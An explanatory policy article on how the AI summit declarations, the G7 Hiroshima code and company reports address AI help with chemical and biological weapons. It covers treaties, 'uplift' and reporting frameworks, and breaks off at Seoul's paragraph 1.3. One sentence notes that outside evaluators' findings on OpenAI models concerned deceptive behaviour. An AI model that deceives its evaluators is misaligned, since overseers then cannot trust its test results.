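# Chemical and biological misuse in the AI safety summit declarations and commitments

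## What are the AI summits, and which treaties ban chemical and biological weapons?

The AI summits are international meetings at which governments, and sometimes technology companies, issue public texts about the benefits and dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. The United Kingdom held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea, France and India hosted the next three, and Switzerland plans to host the fifth in June 2027. Two days before the Bletchley summit, the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, published a code of conduct for AI developers that covers some of the same topics. Most of these texts concern frontier AI, the summits' term for general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable existing ones.

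Only some of the summit texts mention the danger that an AI system could help a person make a chemical or biological weapon. International law already bans both kinds of weapon through two treaties and a UN Security Council resolution, all of which predate these AI systems.

### The summits and their texts

The G7 leaders issued their code on 30 October 2023. It recommends practices to organisations that develop advanced AI. The code grew out of the Hiroshima Process, which the leaders had begun in May at their meeting in Hiroshima, Japan.

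The Bletchley summit followed on 1 and 2 November. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration on the opening day, according to the UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023). The hosts also announced a "mini virtual summit" with South Korea within six months and a full meeting in France after a year. The Korean event became a summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024, and the French one was delayed until February 2025.

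The Seoul summit produced several texts with different signatories. On 21 May, the leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted the Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI, with an annexed Statement of Intent on AI safety science. The same day, 16 companies from the United States, China, the Middle East and Europe signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish safety frameworks, which are policies on how they assess and limit severe risks from their models. On 22 May, 27 countries and the EU signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement, which explicitly covers chemical and biological weapons. The list of signatories in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* includes Mexico and New Zealand, which had not signed at Bletchley, but not Brazil, Ireland or China, which had. Chinese representatives joined the day's safety discussions in Seoul,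 but China did not sign the statement.

At the Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, endorsed a Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI for People and the Planet, but the United States and the United Kingdom declined. India held the next summit in New Delhi a year later, scheduled for 16 to 20 February 2026 according to Rediff's *Switzerland to Host 2027 Global AI Summit in Geneva* (2026). The New Delhi Declaration came out a day late, on the Saturday, and the United States and China were both among the 88 countries and international organisations that endorsed it, as Nolan reported in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Companies made separate voluntary commitments there to publish aggregated data about how people use AI and to test models in under-represented languages, neither of which concerns weapons.

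The next summit is due in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda*. Its theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives two priorities, prosperity through AI and its trustworthy, responsible and safe use. Severe misuse is not a separate priority. Swissinfo's *Schweiz soll Risiken bei KI-Gipfel 2027 in Genf ins Zentrum stellen* reports that members of parliament from all six parliamentary groups have asked the government to put global AI risks at the centre of the summit. Their motions would commit Switzerland to seek internationally coordinated minimum standards for the extreme risks of the most capable models. The government has said it is willing to accept the motions, without giving reasons,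 and the lower house has yet to vote, according to cash.ch's *Bundesrat nimmt Forderung nach Führung bei KI-Sicherheit an*.

Governments also issued several texts outside this series in the autumn of 2026. Finland's president and Norway's prime minister launched the first, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), on 21 September. Twenty-two leaders initially backed it. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* pointed out that the leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France were not among them.

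On 9 November President Macron of France gathered about 50 participants, some in person and some by video, and the meeting ended with the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The same text also circulates as the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which is easily confused with the statement from the 2025 Paris summit, a different document with different signatories. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), the 2026 text returns to the subject of weapons, saying that evaluations are to give special attention to malicious use in cybersecurity and in the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) field.

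Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* lists six states that initially signed the Paris Call: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The leaders of Japan, the United Kingdom and Sierra Leone had taken part in the talks, along with the US Treasury Secretary, but their countries were not on the list. Two weeks later, Macron spoke of 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* (2026).

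| Date | Text | States | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | G7 Hiroshima code of conduct | G7 leaders issued it | None signed; the code is addressed to them |
| 1 November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 and the EU | None |
| 21 May 2024 | Seoul Declaration | 10 and the EU | None |
| 21 May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments | None | 16 at first |
| 22 May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | 27 and the EU | None |
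| 11 February 2025 | Paris summit statement | About 60, without the US and UK | None |
| 21 February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | 88 countries and international organisations | None |
| February 2026 | New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments | None; the Indian government announced them | Global frontier developers and Indian firms |
| 21 September 2026 | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | 22 leaders at first | None |
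| 9 November 2026 | Paris Call | 6 at first | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and others |

The Paris Call is the only text in the table that states and companies signed together.

### Declarations, codes and treaties

None of the texts in the table is legally binding. They are public political commitments, and a government or company that breaks one loses some reputation but can't be taken to court for it. The different names mostly reflect who is speaking. In a declaration, governments set out shared views and intentions. Ministers do the same in a ministerial statement, which is equally non-binding. In a company commitment, firms make promises about their own conduct. A code of conduct sets out recommended behaviour for others. The G7 governments, for example, wrote the Hiroshima code for AI developers to follow.

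A treaty is a written agreement between states (or international organisations) that they intend to be governed by international law. That intention matters more than the title, so a "declaration" could in principle be binding if its parties meant it to be. In practice, states show that they intend to be bound by following a formal procedure. They negotiate and sign a text, then ratify it, usually with the approval of their parliaments, and the treaty takes effect once enough of them have ratified it. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed 65 ratifications and took more than four years from signature to entry into force, whereas the Bletchley governments published their declaration on the first morning of talks.

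Once a treaty is in force, its parties must carry it out in good faith, and a state that breaks it is legally responsible to the others. A company cannot become a party to such a treaty, so governments that want a treaty to cover an AI developer have to pass national laws that apply to the developer.

Softer forms of agreement can be reached quickly, and governments that would never accept inspection or enforcement can still sign them. It is hard to imagine the United States and China agreeing on a binding AI text in the few months Britain had to prepare Bletchley. A familiar drawback is weak enforcement, which the French safety group CeSIA complained about in the Paris Call, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. But the computer scientist Stuart Russell told Nolan he hoped the New Delhi company commitments would begin a process leading to binding international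 agreements.

That process has made little progress. On 23 November 2026 the UN and Barbados ended a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown by asking states to develop a common framework for AI risks within a year. Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* described the closing text as a political appeal by the hosts and noted that it was still unclear which states would join it.

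### The two conventions and Resolution 1540

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, bans the development, production, stockpiling and acquisition of biological and toxin weapons. Nearly 190 states belong to it. It has no verification body, but a small office in Geneva supports the members' meetings, and a state that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council. Some governments, including the British, call it the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention.

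The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) followed in 1997. It bans the development, production, stockpiling, transfer and use of chemical weapons, and requires members to destroy any they hold. Its 193 members include almost every state, though as of 2025 Egypt and North Korea had not joined and Israel had signed without ratifying. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, checks compliance, and its inspectors visit both industrial plants and military sites. In 2023 the OPCW confirmed that the last declared stockpile had been destroyed.

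The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 in 2004 under its powers in the UN Charter. The Charter is a treaty and the resolution is not, but the resolution binds all UN members without ratification. It requires them to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state actors, meaning people or groups not acting under the lawful authority of a state, such as terrorist groups. States must pass and enforce laws to prevent this and control the relevant materials. A Council committee collects states' reports on what they have done, but it has no inspectors.

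The resolution matters because the summit texts, where they mention these weapons, are mostly about misuse by private actors. The two conventions apply first to governments, which must then prohibit the same conduct by people on their territory. Ministers at Seoul named both conventions in their statement.

### What "uplift" means

Making a chemical or biological weapon has always taken specialist knowledge, practical experience, materials and time, and for most of the last century only states could combine them. The best-known exception is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group with substantial funds and some trained scientists. It killed 13 people with a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway in 1995, but its attempts at biological weapons failed. The summit texts reflect a concern that an AI system might supply some of the expertise such groups lack, by explaining what a specialist would or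 by spotting mistakes that would otherwise end the attempt.

People disagree about how far an AI system could do this, and the Aum case can support either side. Expert advice from an AI system would remove a real barrier if most would-be attackers are held back by a lack of such advice, but it would make less difference if the harder problems are obtaining materials and learning skills that come only with long practice.

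The quantity in dispute is usually called uplift, which is how much an AI system improves a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with the tools they would otherwise have. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person working with books and a search engine has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, and that an AI model raises it to 5 in 1,000. The uplift is then a factor of five, although it sounds negligible when stated as 0.4 percentage points. If 100 such people tried each year, the expected rate would rise from one success every ten years to one every two years. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much damage a single success does, and a contagious disease could spread beyond the people first exposed.

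Public discussion tends to leave out the comparison with what a person could do without the model. A model may produce an alarming answer and still give almost no uplift, because the person could have found the same material in a library. An expert may gain little from a model that would help a beginner a great deal, or the reverse, if only the expert knows enough to use the answer. The baseline also changes when a capable model becomes free for anyone to download, because that model is now one of the tools that people "would otherwise have". The next model may then show only a small uplift over it, even as the total gain over a world without AI keeps growing.

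Developers can't exclude the subject entirely, because much of the knowledge that would help an attacker is also used in medicine, farming and the chemical industry. Refusing every question about pathogens or toxic substances would block doctors and vaccine researchers along with the rare person who means harm.

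## How did the Bletchley summit describe the chemical and biological risk?

The Bletchley Declaration covers the chemical and biological risk in a single phrase. Explicit references to weapons appear instead in papers that Britain published around the time of the summit, which the other governments did not have to approve.

### The wording of the Declaration

The relevant passage is the fourth paragraph of the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), where the governments define frontier AI to include both general-purpose models and "specific narrow AI" that could cause harm. They name intentional misuse and unintended problems of control as sources of substantial risk, and say they are "especially concerned by such risks in domains such as cybersecurity and biotechnology". They also see "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm,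 either deliberate or unintentional" in the models' most significant capabilities.

The rest of the text is no more specific. The words "weapon", "chemical" and "terrorist" do not appear, and neither do the BWC, the CWC or Resolution 1540. The governments promise to work through "existing international fora and other relevant initiatives", which could include the meetings of BWC members, but they do not name a specific forum.

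Biotechnology is an industry and a field of research, so a risk in that domain could be a deliberately released pathogen, a laboratory accident or a badly designed drug. The Declaration does not mention chemistry, so it covers nerve agents only if the words "such as" before its list of domains are read to include them. Its sentence about catastrophic harm refers to the models' capabilities in general.

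Still, the governments probably had biological attacks in mind, because the phrase comes straight after their reference to intentional misuse. Matt Clifford, a technology investor who represented Prime Minister Rishi Sunak in preparing the summit, read it that way. In the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), he told MPs a week after the summit that the Declaration talks about whether AI could help a terrorist build a bioweapon, though the text contains no such example.

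### The more explicit British papers

The UK government had put biological attacks on the agenda from the start. Its *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists misuse as the first risk, and the first example is an attacker who uses AI to help with a biological or cyber-attack. When the government announced the summit's aims that September, its example of a dangerous capability was wider access to information that could undermine biosecurity. The government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* added that the summit would focus on misuse by non-state actors.

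The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper published on 25 October 2023 for the summit, described the risk most fully. It said that frontier AI may help bad actors "design biological or chemical weapons" and will almost certainly continue to lower the barriers for less sophisticated actors. Existing models could tailor scientific knowledge to the user and had some ability to design laboratory experiments and find faults in them.

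The paper also covers specialised biological design tools, which can, for example, generate new proteins. Officials left powerful narrow systems outside the paper's main scope but pointed out that a general model could make such tools easier to use. Developers often release the tools openly, which makes safeguards hard to apply. The Declaration's reference to narrow AI could cover this concern.

Officials qualified these warnings, judging that current systems still had a limited impact on biological and chemical security and that significant barriers remained for novel laboratory work. They noted that experts disagreed about the size of the biosecurity risk. They also said it was unclear whether the models provided any uplift over existing tools such as web search, because studies had shown what models could produce without yet controlling for those tools.

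A week later, much of that caution had gone. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summarises the summit's first roundtable, on misuse, which was chaired by François-Philippe Champagne, Canada's industry minister. According to the summary, GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, and its equivalents "make it slightly easier for less sophisticated bad actors" to carry out attacks, including "designing biological or chemical weapons". The risk would grow as models became more capable and easier to obtain, and governments would need to add to the safeguards that companies had begun to build.

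"Slightly easier" is a claim about uplift, and the summary contains no evidence for it. The claim may have come from the government's AI taskforce. Emran Mian, the senior official who appeared with Clifford, told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the taskforce's early work had informed all the roundtables and that much of it had not been peer reviewed. He did not describe any biological experiment.

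RAND researchers were still running the comparison that would have settled the matter, testing language models against ordinary web search for bioweapons work, according to *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* by Michael Frank of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Clifford told the MPs that the risk from current models was "relatively low", and that it was an open question whether one could help plan a biological attack from end to end. Even "slightly" may therefore have been a stronger claim than anyone could support in November 2023.

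These documents also differ in who endorsed them. All the governments at the summit, including China, agreed the Declaration, so it shows what they were all willing to state in public. New Zealand joined it in October 2024. The discussion paper opens with a notice that it represents neither British policy nor the views of the eight experts who commented on it. Britain published the roundtable summaries as chair of the summit, after discussing the points with each roundtable's chair, and "not as a UK government policy document". No government, including Britain's, formally adopted the sentence about biological or chemical weapons.

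### Why is the agreed text vaguer?

No participant appears to have publicly explained who chose the word "biotechnology" or why the governments did not mention weapons. The available clues support different explanations.

Milligan and Deutsch (2023), in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*, described an early draft, dated 16 October, that had gone to the summit's participants. They reported that it already expressed particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and they quoted no mention of weapons. The general wording was therefore probably in place at least two weeks before the summit. But they quoted only extracts, and Britain may have consulted other governments before it circulated the draft.

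The negotiators did soften the draft. They changed "dangerous" capabilities to "significant" or "harmful" ones, and replaced a description of AI systems that "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" with "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". As far as the extracts show, the changes affected the general tone and the passage on loss of control, but the biological reference stayed the same.

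China's involvement is the most obvious explanation for why the declaration did not name chemical or biological weapons, and some evidence supports it. Sunak emphasised China's signature, and in the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023) he rebuked both those who had opposed inviting China and those who had thought an agreement with it impossible. Clifford told MPs, while describing the effort to find common ground with Beijing, that "we obviously had to keep the declaration relatively high-level". In ChinaTalk's *Matt Clifford*, an interview about the summit, he distinguished a global layer of agreement, which the organisers had always expected to be "thin", from a thicker one among Western countries. Six months later, ministers at Seoul named the weapons in a statement that China did not sign.

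Other evidence fits less well. Clifford also told ChinaTalk that the talks in Beijing had been more like "pushing on an open door" than anyone on his side expected. Researchers at the Beijing Academy of AI had talked about CBRN risks in much the same terms as their Western counterparts. Fortune (2023), citing the Financial Times, reported that several Chinese academics at the summit had signed a call for stricter measures than those in the Declaration. Researchers don't negotiate for the Chinese government, so their openness is only weak evidence of what its diplomats would have accepted. The official position was friendly but general. The South China Morning Post's *China, US and EU agree to work together on artificial intelligence safety* (2023) reported that Wu Zhaohui, the vice-minister who led for China, offered more collaboration on an international "governance framework".

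When MPs asked Clifford which points had been hardest to agree, he declined to discuss the negotiations but named three unresolved themes, none of them about weapons: open-source models, how broadly to define safety, and the gap between the few countries that build AI and the many that only use it. Frank thought countries should find it "reasonably easy" to agree on measures against dangerous biological agents, partly because he believed all the countries present had joined the BWC, though Israel has not.

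The UK government issued the *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) in its own name on 2 November, and it needed no Chinese signature. It lists misuse among the most pressing risks but does not mention chemical or biological weapons either, which makes it hard to blame the omission on China alone. Haste may have mattered as much. Clifford worked on the summit for only ten weeks beforehand, and people who need 28 governments to agree quickly tend to choose broad words. This is a guess, and China could still have objected privately.

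Opinions differ on whether such a general text was worth having. A commentator for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, called it "a rather jumbled collection of commonplace platitudes about AI". *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, from Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, was more measured, calling it "relatively thin on detail". Clifford argued that China felt behind in AI in late 2023 and was unusually willing to talk, and that even thin language agreed in writing then might help when relations became harder. However, the governments put very little in writing about biological weapons.

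### The dispute over the summit's scope

Many civil society groups objected that Britain had chosen the wrong risks. They argued that by concentrating on catastrophes from frontier AI, the summit neglected harms that existing systems were already causing, such as discrimination, disinformation and job losses. Some went further and said that large companies had taken over the idea of AI safety. Frank reported that most of the groups that had come to London for the summit met at the British Library because they were not invited to Bletchley Park.

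US Vice President Kamala Harris made a version of the same argument at the American embassy on the first day. She asked whether it is not "existential for him" when a faulty algorithm removes an elderly man from his healthcare plan. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, had already criticized "frontier" as an "undefinable moving-target term" that left existing models out of regulation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*.

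The organisers replied that critics had exaggerated the choice. Mian told MPs that the split between groups concerned with present harms and companies concerned with existential ones was "massively oversold", and that civil society organisations of both kinds had attended. Clifford rejected the contrast between short-term and long-term risks because he expected much more powerful models within a year. He also said that officials had demonstrated bias to participants by showing them a model that gave less ambitious advice when cues suggested the user was working class. One of the eight roundtables covered AI's effects on society, and according to its summary, existing systems pose "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". Britain noted in its closing summary that work on frontier risks did not exclude work on current ones.

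The reply is convincing about the agenda but less so about priorities. Three of the four roundtables on risks dealt with frontier dangers, and Clifford conceded to MPs that the summit had focused "in particular on catastrophic risk" and that it was "completely legitimate" to say AI's harms go far beyond that. In the Declaration, though, the governments gave the critics' concerns a fair amount of space. They wrote a whole paragraph on matters such as fairness, bias and privacy, which they called "critically important", and only one word on biotechnology.

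### What the summit launched

Besides the Declaration and the plans for two further summits, the meeting began four pieces of work:

- All the countries present backed a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as chair.
- Ten countries, the EU and leading AI companies supported state-led testing of new models before release.
- Britain launched an AI Safety Institute to test models and do research on their safety.
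- Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and other partners announced an £80 million programme on AI for development, working mainly in Africa.

The testing plan related most directly to biological weapons. Clifford told MPs that companies could not adequately test for some national security risks by themselves, because they lacked knowledge of "the most extreme cyber, bio and other threats".

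China took no part in this plan. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the participants as Western governments and companies, along with Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Clifford denied that there had been a disagreement. He said that the organisers had always intended to hold a session for "like-minded" countries on the second day, and that Chinese and Western AI companies did not serve each other's markets. The plan was no more binding than the Declaration, and Clifford acknowledged that a company could in theory "renege and walk away from it tomorrow".

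## What does the G7 Hiroshima code of conduct ask of developers?

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, issued two days before the Bletchley summit, recommends eleven actions. The first covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks and the non-state actors who might exploit them. All seven governments then accepted the Bletchley declaration, which mentions only "biotechnology". Probably none of them had insisted on the vaguer word, although a government may write more freely when it is telling companies what to do.

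### What Action 1 requires

Under Action 1, developers should identify, evaluate and mitigate risks throughout an AI system's life. They should test the system in several ways, including red-teaming, in which testers try to make it produce dangerous or unwanted results. Some testers should come from outside the company, and testing should take place in secure conditions and at several stages, particularly before release.

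The leaders then list seven kinds of risk to which organisations "commit to devote attention" in this testing, "as appropriate". CBRN risks come first, with the example that advanced AI could make it easier for people, including non-state actors, to develop, design, acquire or use weapons. The other six include hacking, models that copy themselves, and bias.

"Commit" is an odd verb here, because no company signed the code. The G7 leaders wrote it, and developers can endorse it if they wish. A developer that does so promises to look for the risk, but promises little else about these weapons specifically. The code doesn't set a capability threshold at which stronger safeguards become necessary, or specify a test result that would oblige the developer to halt. The words "as appropriate" also let the developer decide whether a given system needs CBRN testing. That discretion is sensible for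 a company that makes translation software, but frontier developers have it too.

Whether a system lowers barriers depends on its uplift, meaning how much more people can do with it than without it, but the code does not call for developers to make that comparison. A developer could test a model on a few hundred biology questions, record a high score, release the model, and still claim to have devoted attention to the risk.

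Other parts of the code go further, but in general terms. Testing and mitigation should ensure that systems do not pose "unreasonable risks", and developers commit to working with others on measures against the listed risks. The leaders say in the preamble that it is "not acceptable" to develop or deploy systems in ways that facilitate terrorism or pose substantial risks to safety and security. Read strictly, this wording rules out releasing a model that would give a terrorist serious help with a nerve agent. But the developer designs the test, runs it and decides what counts as "substantial".

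Four of the later actions also bear on misuse:

- Developers should monitor their systems for misuse after release.
- They should publish details of their safety evaluations, and the results of red-teaming, for every significant new release.
- They should share information about dangerous capabilities with other organisations and, where appropriate, with public authorities.
- They should protect model weights, the numerical values that a thief would need to run a model without the developer's safeguards.

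A company that did all this conscientiously would do much more than look for risks. *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* (Habuka and Socol de la Osa, 2025) describes non-binding guidelines of this kind as "soft law", which can help companies prevent harm but does not guarantee that they will follow it. The G7 leaders presented the code as something to follow while governments worked on more detailed or lasting rules.

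The leaders cited international human rights law, the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights and the OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises, but not the BWC, the CWC or Resolution 1540. One possible reason is that the Guiding Principles and the OECD Guidelines are addressed to businesses, whereas the weapons treaties bind states. However, the same sentence reminds states of their obligations under human rights law, and the leaders could have added a similar reminder about weapons. "Non-state actors" is also a standard term in Resolution 1540, so the idea was familiar to the governments involved.

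### Where the "barriers to entry" wording came from

In July 2023, the White House had already announced voluntary commitments by seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In the first commitment, the companies promised to test new models for several risks, in wording very close to the G7's. Similar wording later appeared in recital 110 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024. A recital explains an EU law but does not create duties by itself.

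| | White House commitments (July 2023) | G7 code (October 2023) | EU AI Act, recital 110 (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct is described | The companies' own | Developers in general | None directly; the recital explains the law |
| Attention to the risk | "significant attention" | "devote attention", "as appropriate" | "the need to pay attention" |
| Risks | Biological, chemical, radiological | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear |
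| Wording on barriers | "lower barriers to entry for weapons development, design, acquisition, or use" | "lower barriers to entry, including for non-state actors"; the barriers are to "weapons development, design acquisition, or use" | "barriers to entry can be lowered, including for weapons development, design acquisition, or use" |

The G7 code adds nuclear risks and non-state actors to the earlier wording. It also weakens the commitment by replacing "significant attention" with attention "as appropriate". A missing comma turns "design, acquisition" into "design acquisition", which has no clear meaning.

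The EU legislators kept all four kinds of risk but removed the mention of non-state actors. The word "including", which had introduced those actors, now introduces weapons development, and the legislators did not add the missing comma.

That error is good evidence that the EU's wording on CBRN risks came from the G7 text. The recital also repeats the G7's unusual warning about a chain reaction that could affect "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community". It attributes the list only to "international approaches", without naming them. The recital evidently draws on the Bletchley Declaration as well, because just before the CBRN risks it mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", which is the Declaration's phrase.

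The evidence for the earlier step, from the White House to the G7, also comes mostly from the wording of the texts. The first five risks appear in the same order in both. Both also qualify the item on hacking with the same remark, that such capabilities may be useful for defence and "might be appropriate to include in a system". Two sets of drafters would be unlikely to arrive at that independently. The White House said in July that it wanted the commitments to complement Japan's leadership of the Hiroshima Process, and that it had consulted Japan and other governments about them. This shows that it intended to influence the G7's work, but the G7 leaders credited only the OECD's AI principles and their own guiding principles. Habuka and Socol de la Osa observe that the code builds on existing policies in the G7 countries, but they do not trace the origin of this clause.

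On the day the code came out, President Biden issued an executive order, since revoked, that used a similar phrase. It defined one class of risky models partly by whether they could substantially lower "the barrier of entry for non-experts" to CBRN weapons. The word "substantially" at least suggested a threshold, which the G7 leaders had left out.

The statements in these texts that AI lowers the barriers to such weapons probably all come from one American sentence rather than from separate official findings. None of the three texts in the table defines a barrier or explains how to measure one.

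### The reporting framework

In the code, the G7 leaders promised to develop "monitoring tools and mechanisms" to help organisations stay accountable. Their ministers asked the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, to do this. According to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), the request followed a ministerial declaration at Trento, Italy, in March 2024. The OECD ran a pilot that summer and opened the finished system in February 2025. Companies can choose to fill in a questionnaire, and the OECD publishes their answers.

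The original form, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has seven sections based on the code's eleven actions. None of its questions mentions chemical, biological or CBRN risks. The nearest ones ask how an organisation classifies risks "such as unreasonable risks", how it evaluates misuse, how it tests whether a model is fit to leave development, and which evaluation results it makes public. The OECD turned Action 1 into questions but left out the action's list of risks for developers to consider, so a company can complete the form without mentioning chemical or biological risks.

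Nineteen organisations had reported when the OECD published the first answers in April 2025. A guide for new participants from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, *広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き* (2026), lists 25 as of 1 May 2026, including nine Japanese and seven American organisations. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and a preparatory school in South Korea are on the list, but Meta, xAI and the French developer Mistral are not. A question about nerve agents would have been irrelevant to many of the participants, which may be one reason why the OECD kept the form general.

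### What three developers wrote about testing

OpenAI gave the clearest answer. Its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) lists the "ability to assist with cyber or chemical and biological attacks" among the risks the company considers. Before releasing a model, OpenAI evaluates its chemical and biological capabilities through internal tests, red-teaming and work with outside groups. The company also goes beyond Action 1 by describing two levels in its safety framework. A model rated "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one rated "Critical" needs them before further development.

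The report contains no results from any of these tests. Instead, OpenAI links to twelve of its system cards, which are technical reports on individual models, without indicating which ones cover biology. Several are for image and video generators. OpenAI also says it worked with the American and British AI safety institutes, but the outside findings it highlights concern deceptive behaviour and the ability to work autonomously.

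Google's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is also detailed, but its answers on testing do not mention chemistry or biology. Google lists self-proliferation (a model spreading copies of itself), offensive cybersecurity, child safety and persuasion as examples of what it tests for. It also says that outside groups, including a government body, tested Gemini 1.5 on "topics within a particular domain area", but does not name the domain. The safety framework cited in the same report does cover CBRN misuse, so the omission does not show that Google ignored the danger.

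Anthropic answered nearly every question in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) by referring the reader to a section of its Transparency Hub, a set of pages on its website. The answers do not mention chemical or biological tests, though Anthropic links to the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then its newest model.

These three submissions differ mainly in how each company chose to fill in an open text box, so they are not good evidence that only OpenAI tested for biological misuse. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, reported that answers across the whole set of submissions varied widely, in part because the form had so little structure. Brookings, a Washington think tank, found that the framework's flexibility made submissions harder to compare and left the framework's purpose and audience unclear.

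### Could a reader check the answers?

A patient reader can follow the links to check whether a company has published an account of chemical or biological tests. A published account is some evidence that the company ran them, because a false public statement could damage its reputation. It is much harder to judge how good the tests were, because reports often omit details that an outsider would need to repeat them. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since a full list of questions and correct answers about dangerous pathogens could help an attacker.

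An official body could privately inspect evidence that would be dangerous to publish in full, but the OECD does not do this. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* allows its staff to ask for supporting information that is not public. However, they check only that the organisation is based in an eligible country, has answered every question and has provided working links. They do not "assess or verify the substance of submissions", and a listing on the OECD's site does not certify that a company follows the code.

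The framework's only real sanction is that the OECD can remove an organisation whose conduct does not match its report, and this depends on somebody else discovering the mismatch. Most answers to the original form were general descriptions of process, so it would often be difficult to show that a company's conduct did not match its answers. For example, a company's statement that it evaluates biological capabilities is true even if the evaluation is weak.

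Linked pages can also change after a developer submits its report. Many answers in Anthropic's April 2025 submission link to its *Voluntary Commitments* page, which now refers to SB 53, a California law passed later that year. The company has therefore edited the page since it reported, and a reader would need an archived copy to be sure what it told the G7 at the time.

### Has the G7 changed the wording since 2023?

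The leaders called the code a "living document" and promised to review it as necessary. *Documents of Achievement*, the official Hiroshima Process page run by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, still carried the CBRN clause unchanged in February 2026. The G7 texts of 2024 and 2025 therefore did not amend it, though leaders and ministers may have raised CBRN risks in other statements.

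The G7's follow-up work on the code focused on reporting and on helping smaller businesses. Under Italy's presidency in 2024, ministers concentrated on the reporting system. During its 2025 presidency, Canada produced a toolkit to help small and medium-sized businesses apply the code when they adopt AI. In May 2026, during France's presidency, the OECD launched a second version of the questionnaire, also with smaller firms in mind. The Japanese guide, published in June 2026, still sets out the eleven actions of 2023 and reports that 57 organisations had signalled they would take part in the new version.

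In the OECD's new form, the *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, organisations can tick a box to show that they define thresholds for dangerous capabilities which, "once reached, require safeguards", with CBRN capability as the first example. This checkbox is more specific than anything in Action 1, and it probably reflects what the largest developers were already doing, since OpenAI and Google had both described such thresholds in their 2025 reports.

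Still, a reader could learn very little about biological weapons from a tick, because the same box also covers cyberattacks, dangerous autonomy "or other capabilities". A company could truthfully select it with a threshold for hacking and none for pathogens. The OECD has also softened its language about updates. Under its pilot rules, organisations must complete the form at least every 12 months, but in the launch announcement the OECD (2026) only invites them to update their reports annually.

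## What did governments agree at Seoul about chemical and biological weapons?

On 22 May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union agreed that an AI system could pose a severe risk if it helped non-state actors to obtain or use chemical or biological weapons. No other government declaration from the summits names these weapons. The ministers also hoped to prepare proposals, before the Paris summit in February 2025, for the threshold at which such risks become severe. Governments do not appear to have published a shared threshold since.

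### The wording of paragraph 1.3

Paragraph 1.3 of the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for advancing AI safety, innovation and inclusivity* (2024) covers chemical and biological weapons. The ministers begin by saying that assessing a frontier model may involve measuring which of its capabilities could pose severe risks "in context and without appropriate mitigations", so an assessor would ask what the model could do if its safeguards were missing or had failed. Their first example of a severe risk is chemical and biological weapons, which they list before systems that escape human control.

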